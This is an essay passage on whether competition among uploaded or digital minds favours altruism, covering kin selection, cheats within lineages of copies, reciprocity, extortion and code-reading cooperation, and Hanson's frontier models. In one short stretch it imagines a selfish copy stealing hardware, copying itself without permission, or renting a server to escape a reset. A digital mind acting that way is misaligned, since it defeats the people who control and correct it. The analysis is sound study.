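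The example works only with two powers. With three equal powers, an aggressor that destroyed one rival and lost 90% of its own strength would fall from a third of the total to about 9%, and the power that stayed out would hold the rest. A superorganism that cared only about its aims would have good reason to avoid that war.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. In both biology and human organisations, values converge much more on small scales than on large ones, as in a brain compared with a species, or a firm compared with a nation.

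Part of the disagreement is about what values are. Hanson reads Shulman as treating values as a small file that a large mind can store in many places using almost no resources. He thinks it may be impossible to separate values so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. If the benefits of sharing values did outweigh these burdens, that would only show that value-sharing groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that they should cover the world.

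He also objects to using copies of one template for every job. Copies that work at different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into a single mind. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job. Genetic and cultural evolution have also long shaped humans to work in loyal teams, so making minds even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

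Hanson thinks most of the gains that Shulman describes are available through property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without any of them belonging to a superorganism. Uploads could go further by agreeing, before being copied, that a copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Selection would favour minds that accept such deals peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a group. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would add little cost.

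In a later addition, Hanson conceded that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one highly trained upload, and that these copies would find it a bit easier to coordinate. But he objects to inferring from this that copies would coordinate on much larger scales. In another Overcoming Bias post, he compares families of copies to the clans of farming societies. Clans cooperated well internally, but industrial economies suppressed them because people had to change jobs and cities and deal fairly with strangers. He expects upload firms and cities to guard against copies who favour each other over better-qualified outsiders.

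### What the two arguments establish

Hanson and Shulman agree on more than the exchange suggests, since both expect competition to favour minds that accept the deletion of copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an economy of uploads, at a half to a third of the usual cost. He thinks uploads would regard the end of such a copy as something they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. The remaining question is whether the minds that competition favours must also be loyal to a group.

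Shulman doesn't show that copies need shared loyalty to do ordinary work. A copy that agreed to end after an hour may change its mind when the hour is up, but whoever controls the server can end it anyway. Shulman's case for shared loyalty is strongest in war, politics and the theft of software, where contracts are less effective because there is no court to enforce them.

Hanson's evidence about scale is weaker than it looks, because it comes from organisms and organisations whose members can't be restored from a file. A human firm can't replace a disloyal manager with a copy of her from last year. The objection about templates holds only if the gain from specialisation is larger than the gain from uniformity. If a specialist earns 100 and the best all-round copy earns 80, using one template is more profitable only if disloyalty and contracts would cost more than 20 per specialist. A family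 could also keep many specialised templates and test the loyalties of each. The cost of doing so depends on whether training a mind for a job also changes its values, and nobody knows whether it would in uploads.

Both arguments hold even if the winning minds are not altruists in the everyday sense. A mind that thinks of all its copies as itself can accept deletion out of self-interest.

### Selection within and between lineages

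The Price equation shows how selection can favour kindness inside a lineage, a family of copies from one original, without favouring it elsewhere. George Price derived it around 1970, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it as

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is an agent's trait and w its fitness relative to the average. The covariance measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers differences between parents and offspring. When a population consists of groups, the covariance can be split into selection between groups and selection within them.

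Suppose two lineages are the same size, and helpers make up 90% of lineage A and 10% of lineage B. Everyone's basic growth rate is 10%. Each period, a helper gives up 2 percentage points of its own growth to raise the growth of a random member of its lineage by 6 points.

| Lineage | Helpers' growth | Non-helpers' growth | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.4% | 15.4% | 13.6% |
| B | 8.6% | 10.6% | 10.4% |

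Within each lineage, non-helpers do better than helpers, which lowers the helpers' share of the whole population by 0.16 percentage points per period. But lineage A, which contains most of the helpers, grows faster than lineage B, which raises their share by 0.57 points. The net effect is that the helpers' share rises by 0.41 points per period.

We can get the same balance from Hamilton's rule. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* rearranges it into a part between groups and a part within them:

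(b − c)R − c(1 − R).

R is the relatedness within groups. Here it equals 0.64, the fraction of the variation in helping that lies between the lineages. If every member of A helped and no member of B did, as with fresh copies, R would be one and the second part would be zero.

Selection between two lineages, A and B, favors whatever makes one grow faster than the other. A lineage whose members would die for each other can therefore gain more by taking from outsiders than by helping its own members. If each member of A gives up 2 points of growth to raise another member's growth by 6, A's lead increases by 4. If each instead gives up 2 points to lower the growth of someone in B by 6, A's lead also increases by 4, although everyone now grows more slowly. If each gives up 2 points to take 6 from someone in B, A's lead increases by 10.

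As in contests, a lineage with many rivals gains little from pure harm but still gains from theft. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) finds that true spite evolves only when agents aim it at those less related to them than average. Lineages that can recognise their own code could easily target spite this way.

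Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing without a model of who gains what. *Beyond formal equivalence* adds that a difference between groups may come from the qualities of their individual members. If A's original was a better lawyer, A would outgrow B and its helpers would make up a larger share of the population, even if their help achieved nothing.

### How a selfish copy spreads

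The helpers' gain is fragile. If 1% of them stop helping each period because of what they experience, the transmission term lowers their share by 0.50 points, more than the 0.41 points they gain through selection.

Selection then favors copies that have stopped helping. Suppose all the copies in a lineage of a million help one another, so that they all grow by 14% per period. If one copy stops helping but still accepts help, it grows by 16%, and its descendants make up half the lineage after about 800 periods. Once they have replaced the helpers, the lineage grows by only 10%. A mutant that also stole hardware or copied itself without permission would spread much faster.

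Animal bodies face the same problem with cancer. Most animals develop from a single cell, and Howe and colleagues explain that this helps because a mutation that arises during an animal's life either stays in that body or ends up in separate offspring. Offspring that grow from a selfish mutant cell consist entirely of selfish cells, so they lose to offspring made of cooperative ones. Most cancers die with their host, so they have no time to evolve complex adaptations.

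*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) reports a test of this in a fungus. The researchers grew eight cultures of a strain whose colonies fuse on contact and eight of a mutant that can't fuse. After 31 rounds of growth from spores, spore production had fallen in all eight fusing cultures, to an average of a third of its original level, and hadn't changed significantly in the others. The fusing cultures contained cheats that put less into shared growth and took over resources from their partners. When the researchers blocked fusion, three cheats they tested no longer had a significant advantage.

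Each fusing culture had started from a single strain, so its members were almost identical at first, but once colonies had fused, a cheat could live off growth that others had produced. For a lineage of uploads, this suggests keeping each template's resources separate, so that each has to succeed on the output of its own copies.

Restoring copies from a saved state has the same effect as growing an organism from a single cell. A copy that turns selfish on Tuesday leaves no descendants if Wednesday's copies all come from Monday's file. *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus* similarly advises laboratories to use frozen stocks, because cultures maintained by repeated transfer may deteriorate as cheats multiply.

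However, resets erase what the copies have learned, and they don't always remove selfish changes. If a selfish change enters the saved state before testing, every later copy inherits it. A mutant may also escape. Howe and colleagues mention cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that outlive their hosts by spreading from one animal to another. A copy could similarly survive a reset by renting a server elsewhere and, unlike a cancer cell, could plan its escape.

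Policing is the other defence, but closely related agents have little reason to evolve it. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, models a group whose members compete for shares of a common product. If a member's competitiveness is z and the group's average is z̄, then without policing its fitness is

(z/z̄)(1 − z̄).

The first factor is the member's share, and the second is what remains after the damage done by competition. When everyone competes at level z, a small increase in a member's own competitiveness raises its fitness by (1 − z)/z per unit. A small increase in the group's average lowers its fitness by 1/z per unit, and that average rises with the member's own competitiveness in proportion to relatedness, r. Selection stops changing z when these effects balance, at (1 − z)/z = r/z, which gives z = 1 − r and a fitness of r.

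Policing then spreads in a population that has none only if r < 1 − c, where c is the fraction of an individual's resources that policing uses. That fraction must be less than half at a relatedness of 0.5, and less than 2% at 0.98. Cheats can still arise at a relatedness of 0.98. Howe and colleagues report that figure for natural groups of a slime mould, in which some cells gain by avoiding their share of the stalk, the part that dies. A lineage of uploads could therefore end up with too few guards if it relied on selection to produce them. Unlike slime mould, it could foresee the problem and set aside resources for guards in advance.

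Guards need something to compare a copy with. Backups work well against accidental damage to stored files. If a lineage keeps three copies of its goals and each has an independent 1% chance of corruption, two or more are corrupt only about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote nearly always restores the original. But guards can't use a vote to tell whether a change that came from experience is an error or an improvement, and voting fails if all three copies share a flaw.

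*Suicidal selection* describes a similar difficulty in Avida, a software platform in which self-copying programs can evolve to destroy themselves to help their kin. Cheats collect the benefit if the programs count too many others as kin, but counting too few excludes mutants that carry useful new traits. A lineage of minds that deleted every copy whose values had shifted would be safe from selfish mutants, but it could never correct a mistake in its original values.

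### Altruists who care about more than their copies

This kind of cooperation doesn't require a lineage's shared aim to be its own growth. Copies of an impartial altruist could accept deletion because a fresh copy would do more good, and Shulman lists people who reason this way as possible members of a superorganism. Saved states would protect the copies' concern for outsiders from drift as well as they protect any other value.

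Such a lineage could displace self-concerned individuals and still be generous. Suppose a self-concerned upload earns 100 and spends it all on hardware rent, while an altruistic lineage does the same work with half the hardware. The lineage can give away 50 and keep its size. But a rival lineage that uses the same methods and cares only about itself would spend its 50 on expansion, bidding up the rent until the altruists could not give anything away without shrinking.

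A lineage in which everyone helps grows by 14% per period if all the help stays inside it. Altruists who give half their help to their own copies and half to beings outside the competition grow by 11%. They outgrow selfish minds that help nobody, which grow by 10%, but against a lineage that keeps all its help inside, their share falls from half to 1% in about 172 periods.

Hanson's expectation about nepotism somewhat improves the outlook for altruists. A firm that employs many lineages would want workers who treat outsiders fairly, as impartial altruists are inclined to do. But an egoist with no special attachment to its copies might suit the firm just as well, so this preference hurts clannish minds more than it helps altruists.

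Altruists could also cooperate across lineages. Since r measures whether the recipient shares the disposition to help, altruistic uploads of a nurse and an engineer can count as close relatives even if their minds have little else in common. Gifts between them keep resources among altruists if each can verify the other's motives. They would still have to favour fellow altruists over needier recipients.

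## Cooperative strategies in repeated dealings and under heavy selection

Copies of one mind help each other because they share values. Minds with nothing in common can also cooperate, even if they can't see each other's motives, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. Each can stop helping a partner that gives nothing back. Biologists call this direct reciprocity.

### How many reciprocators it takes

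In the repeated donation game, the same two minds play a series of rounds. In each round, each mind either cooperates, which means it gives up c so that its partner gains b, or defects and gives nothing. After each round, another follows with probability w, so the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won a tournament in which Robert Axelrod had game theorists' programs play each other for 200 rounds a game (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

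Suppose a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Two reciprocators earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each over the whole relationship. When a reciprocator meets a defector, it loses c in the first round, the defector gains b, and after that neither gives anything. The average payoffs are

reciprocators: x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c
defectors: xb.

Reciprocators gain share when

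x > c(1 − w) / [w(b − c)].

For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this gives:

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Share that reciprocators must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 75% |

If w, the chance of meeting again, is below c/b (one third here), defectors win however many reciprocators there are. So reciprocity can work only when wb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with w in place of relatedness.

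A lone reciprocator among defectors still loses, because it gives up c to help every new partner and gets nothing back. A little assortment solves this. At w = 0.9, a handful of reciprocators can spread if about 5% of their partners are also reciprocators, while at w = 0.4 they need about 23%.

Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, found that retaliatory conditional cooperators need the smallest share of a population to stay established, and that constant defection is the least robust strategy. In their example with long relationships (w = 0.9), reciprocators need just over 5.6% of the population and defectors need more than 94.4%. Reciprocators have this advantage only in long relationships, since defectors need only a little over 25% when w = 0.4.

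### When competition shortens the horizon

Competition can move a population from one row of the table to another by lowering w. Suppose two minds have a 0.9 chance of meeting again if both survive, but competition shuts down a third of all minds between one dealing and the next. The chance that both survive is then (2/3)², or 4/9, so w falls to 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4. A population with 20% reciprocators would move towards cooperation at w = 0.9 but moves towards defection at w = 0.4, even though nobody's values or abilities have changed.

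Poverty has a similar effect. If a mind will lose its hardware tonight unless it earns a little more, next week's cooperation is worth little to it. The minds that Shulman expects to live on wages equal to their rent would often be in this position.

In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) encoded strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma as genes and let them evolve. Whether populations ended up cooperating or defecting depended on the mutation rate, how fast players were replaced, and memory.

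Digital minds can keep a relationship going after a copy shuts down if another copy inherits its records and takes over its dealings. Even if every worker lasts only an hour, its lineage may deal with the same partner for years, so w should measure how long lineages survive. This requires partners to hold a lineage responsible for what each of its copies did, because a lineage that could disown its past by starting a new account would face almost no retaliation.

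### Stronger selection and the role of luck

Selection intensity is how strongly differences in payoff affect who is copied and who disappears. Fierce competition may both intensify selection and shorten horizons, but these have different effects. In the replicator equation, doubling all payoff differences doubles the speed of change but does not move the 5.6% threshold. More intense selection therefore makes reciprocators spread faster if their share is above the threshold and decline faster if it is below.

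In small populations, intensity also determines how much room there is for luck. The standard model is the Moran process. At each step, one mind makes a copy of itself, with fitter minds more likely to be the one, and the copy takes the place of a randomly chosen mind. If a single newcomer has fitness f relative to everyone else in a population of N, its chance of eventually taking over is

(1 − 1/f) / (1 − 1/fᴺ),

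or 1/N if its fitness is equal to theirs.

Take an unconditional altruist whose giving uses up 2% of its income. If copying is proportional to income, its relative fitness is 0.98. If copying depends five times as strongly on income, its relative fitness is about 0.90, although it gives no more than before. In a population of 100, the chances are:

| Altruist's relative fitness | One altruist takes over a selfish population | One selfish mind takes over an altruistic population | Share of time with only altruists |
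|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.0003% | 10% | 0.003% |

The last column assumes that new altruists and new selfish minds appear at the same rate, a rate low enough that one type has always taken over before the next newcomer arrives.

Altruists therefore have a real chance in a small population under weak selection, but strong selection or a large population removes it. In a population of 1,000, an altruist with a relative fitness of 0.98 has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of taking over. Altruists won't survive by luck in an economy of millions of minds unless many of those minds act as one.

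Reciprocators depend on chance only at the start. In a population of 100 with w = 0.9, they begin to outperform defectors once there are seven of them. Very strong selection makes it harder for them to grow from one to seven by chance, but it speeds up the rest of the takeover.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

Once reciprocators have taken over, an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well as they do. Everyone is cooperating, so nobody ever sees that it would not retaliate. Such minds can become common by chance, which García and van Veelen call neutral drift. Eventually there are so many that a defector does better than the rest of the population. This happens when the unconditional cooperators' share exceeds

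1 − c/(wb),

which is about 63% at w = 0.9 and 17% at w = 0.4. Reciprocators shelter unconditional altruists up to that point, and shorter relationships reduce the number they can shelter.

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, is vulnerable to some combination of other strategies. Tit-for-tat, for example, can be displaced by two kinds of entrant together, though not by either alone. The first kind retaliates only after two defections in a row, and does as well as tit-for-tat among reciprocators. The second defects once and then copies its partner. With w = 0.9, tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with the second kind and earns about 8.9 over the relationship, while the first kind overlooks the initial defection and earns 17.

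Axelrod had concluded that tit-for-tat was stable, and the dispute with him was partly about definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Axelrod required only that no single newcomer do better against the residents than the residents do against each other. Tit-for-tat can meet that condition, but it fails Boyd and Lorberbaum's, because they also considered how a newcomer that ties with the residents would do against third parties.

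García and van Veelen's earlier paper, *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), generalises the result. If relationships are long enough, every equilibrium, including constant defection, has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. A population of constant defectors can't keep out minds that defect first and then copy their partner, because both always defect in that population. Once these copiers are common, a mind that cooperates in its first two rounds can restart cooperation.

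In their simulations, populations did cycle between cooperation and defection. These two-step invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and sometimes for all of them in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies can't end the cycles, and that how new strategies arise matters more.

In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Boyd showed that mistakes change the theorem. A pure strategy can be stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is its own best reply after every possible history. Errors reveal differences that would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether a mind retaliates. But a modified version of tit-for-tat and constant defection both meet this condition, so the result doesn't favour cooperation.

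*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives an optimistic account of how much time a population spends cooperating. In its model, players sometimes switch to a random new strategy. Otherwise, they compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and the selection intensity determines how strongly they respond to the difference. If a gift is worth 1 unit and the role model earned 0.1 more, a player copies the role model's strategy 51% of the time at an intensity of 1, 62% at 10 and 99% at 100.

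In one set of runs, a giver lost 95% as much as the recipient gained, so cooperation produced little net benefit. With 1,000 players and a selection intensity of 100, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when between 0.5% and 5% of players tried a new strategy in each round of updating. When fewer than 0.01% did, it spent more time defecting than cooperating. García and van Veelen used a rate that low in their simulations, which helps explain why their cycles look so much worse.

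Nowak also attributes the collapse of cooperation to drift, usually because reciprocators become too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation by maintaining a variety of strategies, but in a population of 100 it makes cooperation collapse sooner. Extremely strong selection narrows the range of mutation rates that sustain cooperation, because escaping from defection takes some luck and strong selection leaves less to chance.

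This is encouraging for altruists under heavy selection, but mostly in long relationships. Nowak's main results are for games that never end, and most of the mutant strategies respond with a chance of cooperating close to 0 or 1. When new strategies were drawn evenly from the range of possibilities, the population did far worse. A developer who releases many varied minds might reproduce the favourable conditions, but one who copies a single successful mind a billion times with few changes would not.

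### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated game can force a fixed relationship between its own payoff and its partner's. An extortioner uses this to get, for example, twice as much as its partner. In 2013 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin described generous strategies, in which a player instead bears the larger share of any shortfall from the payoffs of full cooperation.

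These strategies depend only on what happened in the last round. Here is one of each, constructed for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1:

| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Generous player's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 30% | 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 50% | 70% |
| Both defected | 0% | 20% |

In a very long game, the average payoffs per round are as follows, with each row showing what one strategy earns against the others:

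| | Against extortioner | Against generous player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 0 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Generous player | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | −0.29 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.14 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0.86 | 3 | 0 |

The extortioner never earns less than its partner. An unconditional cooperator that meets one gets 1.14, and retaliating by defecting would only lower its own payoff. But two extortioners earn nothing from each other, because that is the only way each can earn twice as much as the other. A few generous players can therefore take over a population of extortioners. They earn only 0.67 from an extortioner, less than it earns from them, but they do well enough with each other to come out ahead overall.

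Unconditional altruists can coexist with extortioners. With these payoffs, the population settles at 80% altruists and 20% extortioners, and everyone earns 1.83. A constant defector would earn 2.4 in that population, so plainly selfish agents can destabilize it, as they can Konrad's mixture of altruists and envious agents in contests.

In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, by Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), extortioners play only a temporary role in large populations, helping to move them from selfish strategies to compliant ones, which never earn more than their partners. Compliance doesn't last forever either. The table shows one reason. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as generous players in a peaceful population, so they can spread by chance, and a defector can then earn 3 units a round against them.

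People resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired human players with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners beat every human they met but earned less than the generous partners did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal lowered the humans' own earnings, but lowered the extortioners' even more.

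McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data of this kind in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Players didn't know that their partners were computer programs. They cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with a strongly generous program and 33% with a strongly extortionate one, although cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against either program. When players knew they faced a computer, this difference disappeared.

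So a sense of fairness protected people from extortion where pure concern for their own payoff would not have. A selfish mind that adapts to whatever its partner does is easy to extort, and so is an altruist that simply wants a high total payoff. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortion is harder to discipline when the more competitive player earns an extra reward. Contests among a few large rivals, where relative position matters, would offer such a reward.

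### Learning to cooperate with a selfish partner

McAvoy and colleagues also asked what a mind should try to maximise while it learns how to play. Each learner in their model repeatedly tries a small random change to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if its own payoff rises. Under the alternative, which they call fairness-mediated team learning, a learner mostly keeps changes that raise the partners' total payoff when both earn about the same, and changes that narrow the gap when one earns much more.

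With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other only about 6% of the time. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs cooperated, including pairs that started by always defecting. The team learner occasionally tries cooperating, then finds a conditional strategy under which its partner earns more by cooperating, so the selfish partner cooperates out of self-interest.

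Whether selfish or team learning spreads depends on how long learners have to learn before selection compares them. Selfish learning wins if the comparison comes after fewer than about 20 steps. Team learning wins after about 60 steps, and it can take over from a tiny initial share. This is another way pressure for quick results hurts cooperation, even when the same partners stay together.

Learners that cared only about the total payoff did badly because they tended to cooperate unconditionally while their selfish partners defected. An impartial altruist with a weight of one has this same goal, so in this model it also needs an aversion to unequal outcomes to do well.

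These simulations show that accepting every small, immediate gain is a poor way to learn, not that egoists lose in general. A selfish mind that plans ahead could work out that team learning is in its interest and follow the same rule. Selfish learning can also prevail in some games where selfish pairs already achieve efficient outcomes, such as those in which players do best by taking turns.

### Programs that read each other's code

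Reciprocity depends on partners meeting again, because a mind can only respond to what its partner has already done. But if minds can read each other's source code, they can respond to what a partner is going to do, even if they meet only once.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs that can read each other, where replacing either one would lower that side's payoff (Andrew Critch, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). In the simplest example, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, two such programs earn 2 each. A side that swaps in a defector gets zero, because the code no longer matches and the other program defects too. But adding a harmless comment to one copy also makes both defect, so the method is of little use between minds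 from different developers.

Bárász and colleagues addressed this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by using proofs in place of exact matches. Their approach includes a program known as FairBot, which searches for a proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but a theorem in logic by Martin Löb resolves this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the derivation:

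1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. FairBot's code is enough to prove this conditional statement.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
4. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

A FairBot never gives to a defector, provided its logic proves only true statements. It therefore loses nothing among defectors and, unlike tit-for-tat, needs no minimum share of the population to spread. Two FairBots are enough for the strategy to start growing, even if w is zero. If checking a partner's code uses 0.1 units per meeting, FairBots must make up more than 0.1/2, or 5%, of the population, which is still less than tit-for-tat needs when relationships average ten rounds. Cooperation by proof could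 therefore survive selection pressure that destroys long relationships.

These arguments assume that programs can find the proofs. Critch's paper extends the result to agents with bounded computing resources. But these agents are short programs written for the purpose, and nobody knows how to prove what an emulated brain or a large trained network will do in a given deal. Such minds might instead delegate a deal to a small program that both sides can check and that controls the payment.

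### Secret handshakes

The secret handshake that Robson described is an easier way for cooperators to find each other. In a population of defectors, mutants who cooperate only with partners that send their signal earn 2 from each other and zero from everyone else. The defectors earn zero, so the mutants spread from very small numbers.

A later mutant can exploit the signal by sending it and then defecting. This mutant earns 3 from every cooperator and spreads until the signal is worthless, and then a new signal can start the process again. A program that checks for an exact copy of itself can't be fooled this way, because the signal is the whole program, including the part that cooperates. FairBot checks the other program's behaviour instead of looking for a signal.

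Handshakes can also evolve without access to code. Knight, Harper and colleagues ran Moran processes for all pairs of 164 strategies in the repeated game (*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 2018). The 164 included strategies they had trained to succeed in this process, some of which developed handshakes. Strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting invasion, while those trained to maximise total payoff were the best invaders.

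For an impartial altruist, a handshake has the same drawback as favouring copies, and it even shuts out strangers who would have cooperated.

### What a more capable rival could exploit

The end of a relationship gives defectors an obvious opportunity. Two cooperators who meet for ten rounds earn 20 each. A rival that can tell which round is the last and defects in it earns 21 and leaves its partner with 17. When both sides know the last round, both defect in it, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A rival that is merely better at predicting when a partner will run out of money gets part of this advantage.

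A mind can also be too forgiving. If it cooperates after a partner's defection with probability q, cooperating with it stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 1 − c/(wb), the same limit as for the share of unconditional cooperators. At w = 0.9, a mind in this game can safely forgive 60% of defections but not 70%. A capable rival could find out exactly how much a forgiving mind tolerates by testing it or by running stolen copies of it.

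Longer memory can help players both cooperate and compete. In Nowak's simulations, players that remembered two rounds reached the best outcome in kinds of games where those that remembered one often failed. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a machine-learned strategy that remembers two rounds, outperforms a wide range of others and still fosters cooperation. For games in which the future counts as much as the present, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes strategies that remember three rounds, cooperate with their own kind and never let a partner get ahead in the long run, and argues that they are robust in populations of any size. There may be no best strategy for all conditions. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of tournaments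 with 195 strategies, none of which did well everywhere.

Code-reading gives a more capable mind different ways to exploit an altruist. If the rival can analyse the altruist's code but not vice versa, a FairBot-like altruist will find no proof that the rival will cooperate, so it will defect and lose the deal but not its resources. An altruist that trusts the code it is shown could lose more if the rival has faked it. A rival that finds an error in the altruist's proof checker could make the altruist accept a false proof of cooperation.

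A more capable egoist can also win without any of these methods, since it can reciprocate honestly and still outgrow its partners.

### Genuine altruists or only conditional cooperators?

In these models, selection acts on behaviour rather than motives. A selfish mind that looks far enough ahead cooperates with reciprocators whenever wb > c. A FairBot checks only what its partner will do so, unlike the partners who respond to visible motives, it treats an altruist no better than an egoist whose code guarantees the same action.

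A genuine altruist can still use these strategies, but they may conflict with its judgement in individual cases. If helping gives the partner 3 units and takes 1 from the helper, any mind with an altruism weight above one third wants to help in every round, even when the partner always defects. To act like a reciprocator, it has to consider the later effects of its help. Helping a defector now leads to more defectors later and less help for everybody, which gives an altruist that cares about the long run a reason to refuse. A mind that finds it hard to keep refusing could delegate its dealings to a program that retaliates automatically. I think this approach can resolve most of the conflict between altruism and survival in repeated dealings with competitors, provided relationships last or partners can verify each other's code.

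Retaliation protects altruists from exploitation by competitors, but it doesn't replace what they give to those who can never give anything back, such as animals or people who have nothing to trade. Altruists who make such gifts still fall behind equally able selfish reciprocators in resources, as in the base case.

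## Postponed altruism: competing first and giving later

Altruists who help animals or penniless humans fall behind because they give while the competition continues. An altruist could instead reinvest everything, fight as hard as its selfish rivals, and start giving only once nobody can displace it. Its altruism would then put it at no disadvantage. Paul Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that there is therefore little reason to expect selection to favour self-interest. A mind that wants to fill the universe with happy people must first survive and gather resources, just like a mind that wants to fill it with copies of itself.

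Most of the debate about this idea concerns a race to settle other stars, where competition could last longest.

### The race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. A craft, or "seed", lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows a colony from local materials and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony acts on its own values. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land gets the oasis. The model ignores differences in how much it takes to defend an oasis.

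Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive a flight of distance x. Each colony then has N/A successors on average. If T is the time from one landing to the next, the colonists advance at speed x/T. At a stable leading edge, they choose how long to stay, how far to fly and what seeds to build so as to get

the largest x/T for which N/A ≥ 1.

If colonies at the front regularly had two successors each, some could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther and still not die out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when N/A falls to one, so that an average of one seed per colony survives, however many each colony launches.

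For example, suppose a colony spends 100 years at a star and then launches about a million seeds at half the speed of light, and half the remaining seeds fail every 5 light-years. About one seed is left after 20 halvings, so the colony can aim for a star 100 light-years ahead. The flight takes 200 years and the whole cycle takes 300, so the front moves at a third of the speed of light.

A colony that spends half its resources on making its inhabitants happy can launch only half a million seeds. That allows 19 halvings, or 95 light-years. Its cycle takes 290 years, and it advances 1.7% more slowly. After a million years it is over 5,000 light-years behind the front, and other colonists have already taken the best stars along its path.

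Hanson concludes that selection would make colonists at the leading edge value mainly whatever keeps them there. Any who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences would try to catch up rather than build a lasting civilisation. Colonists at the edge would also accept far fewer seeds in exchange for greater reliability. If seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that fail half as often.

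*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that settled oases take few resources to defend. Frontier colonists still devote little to luxuries, because those resources could speed up growth or travel. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, so he offers this as one scenario among many. His post *On Evolved Values* argues that, under any kind of competition, people who put other values ahead of reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

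### How much a good intention slows a probe

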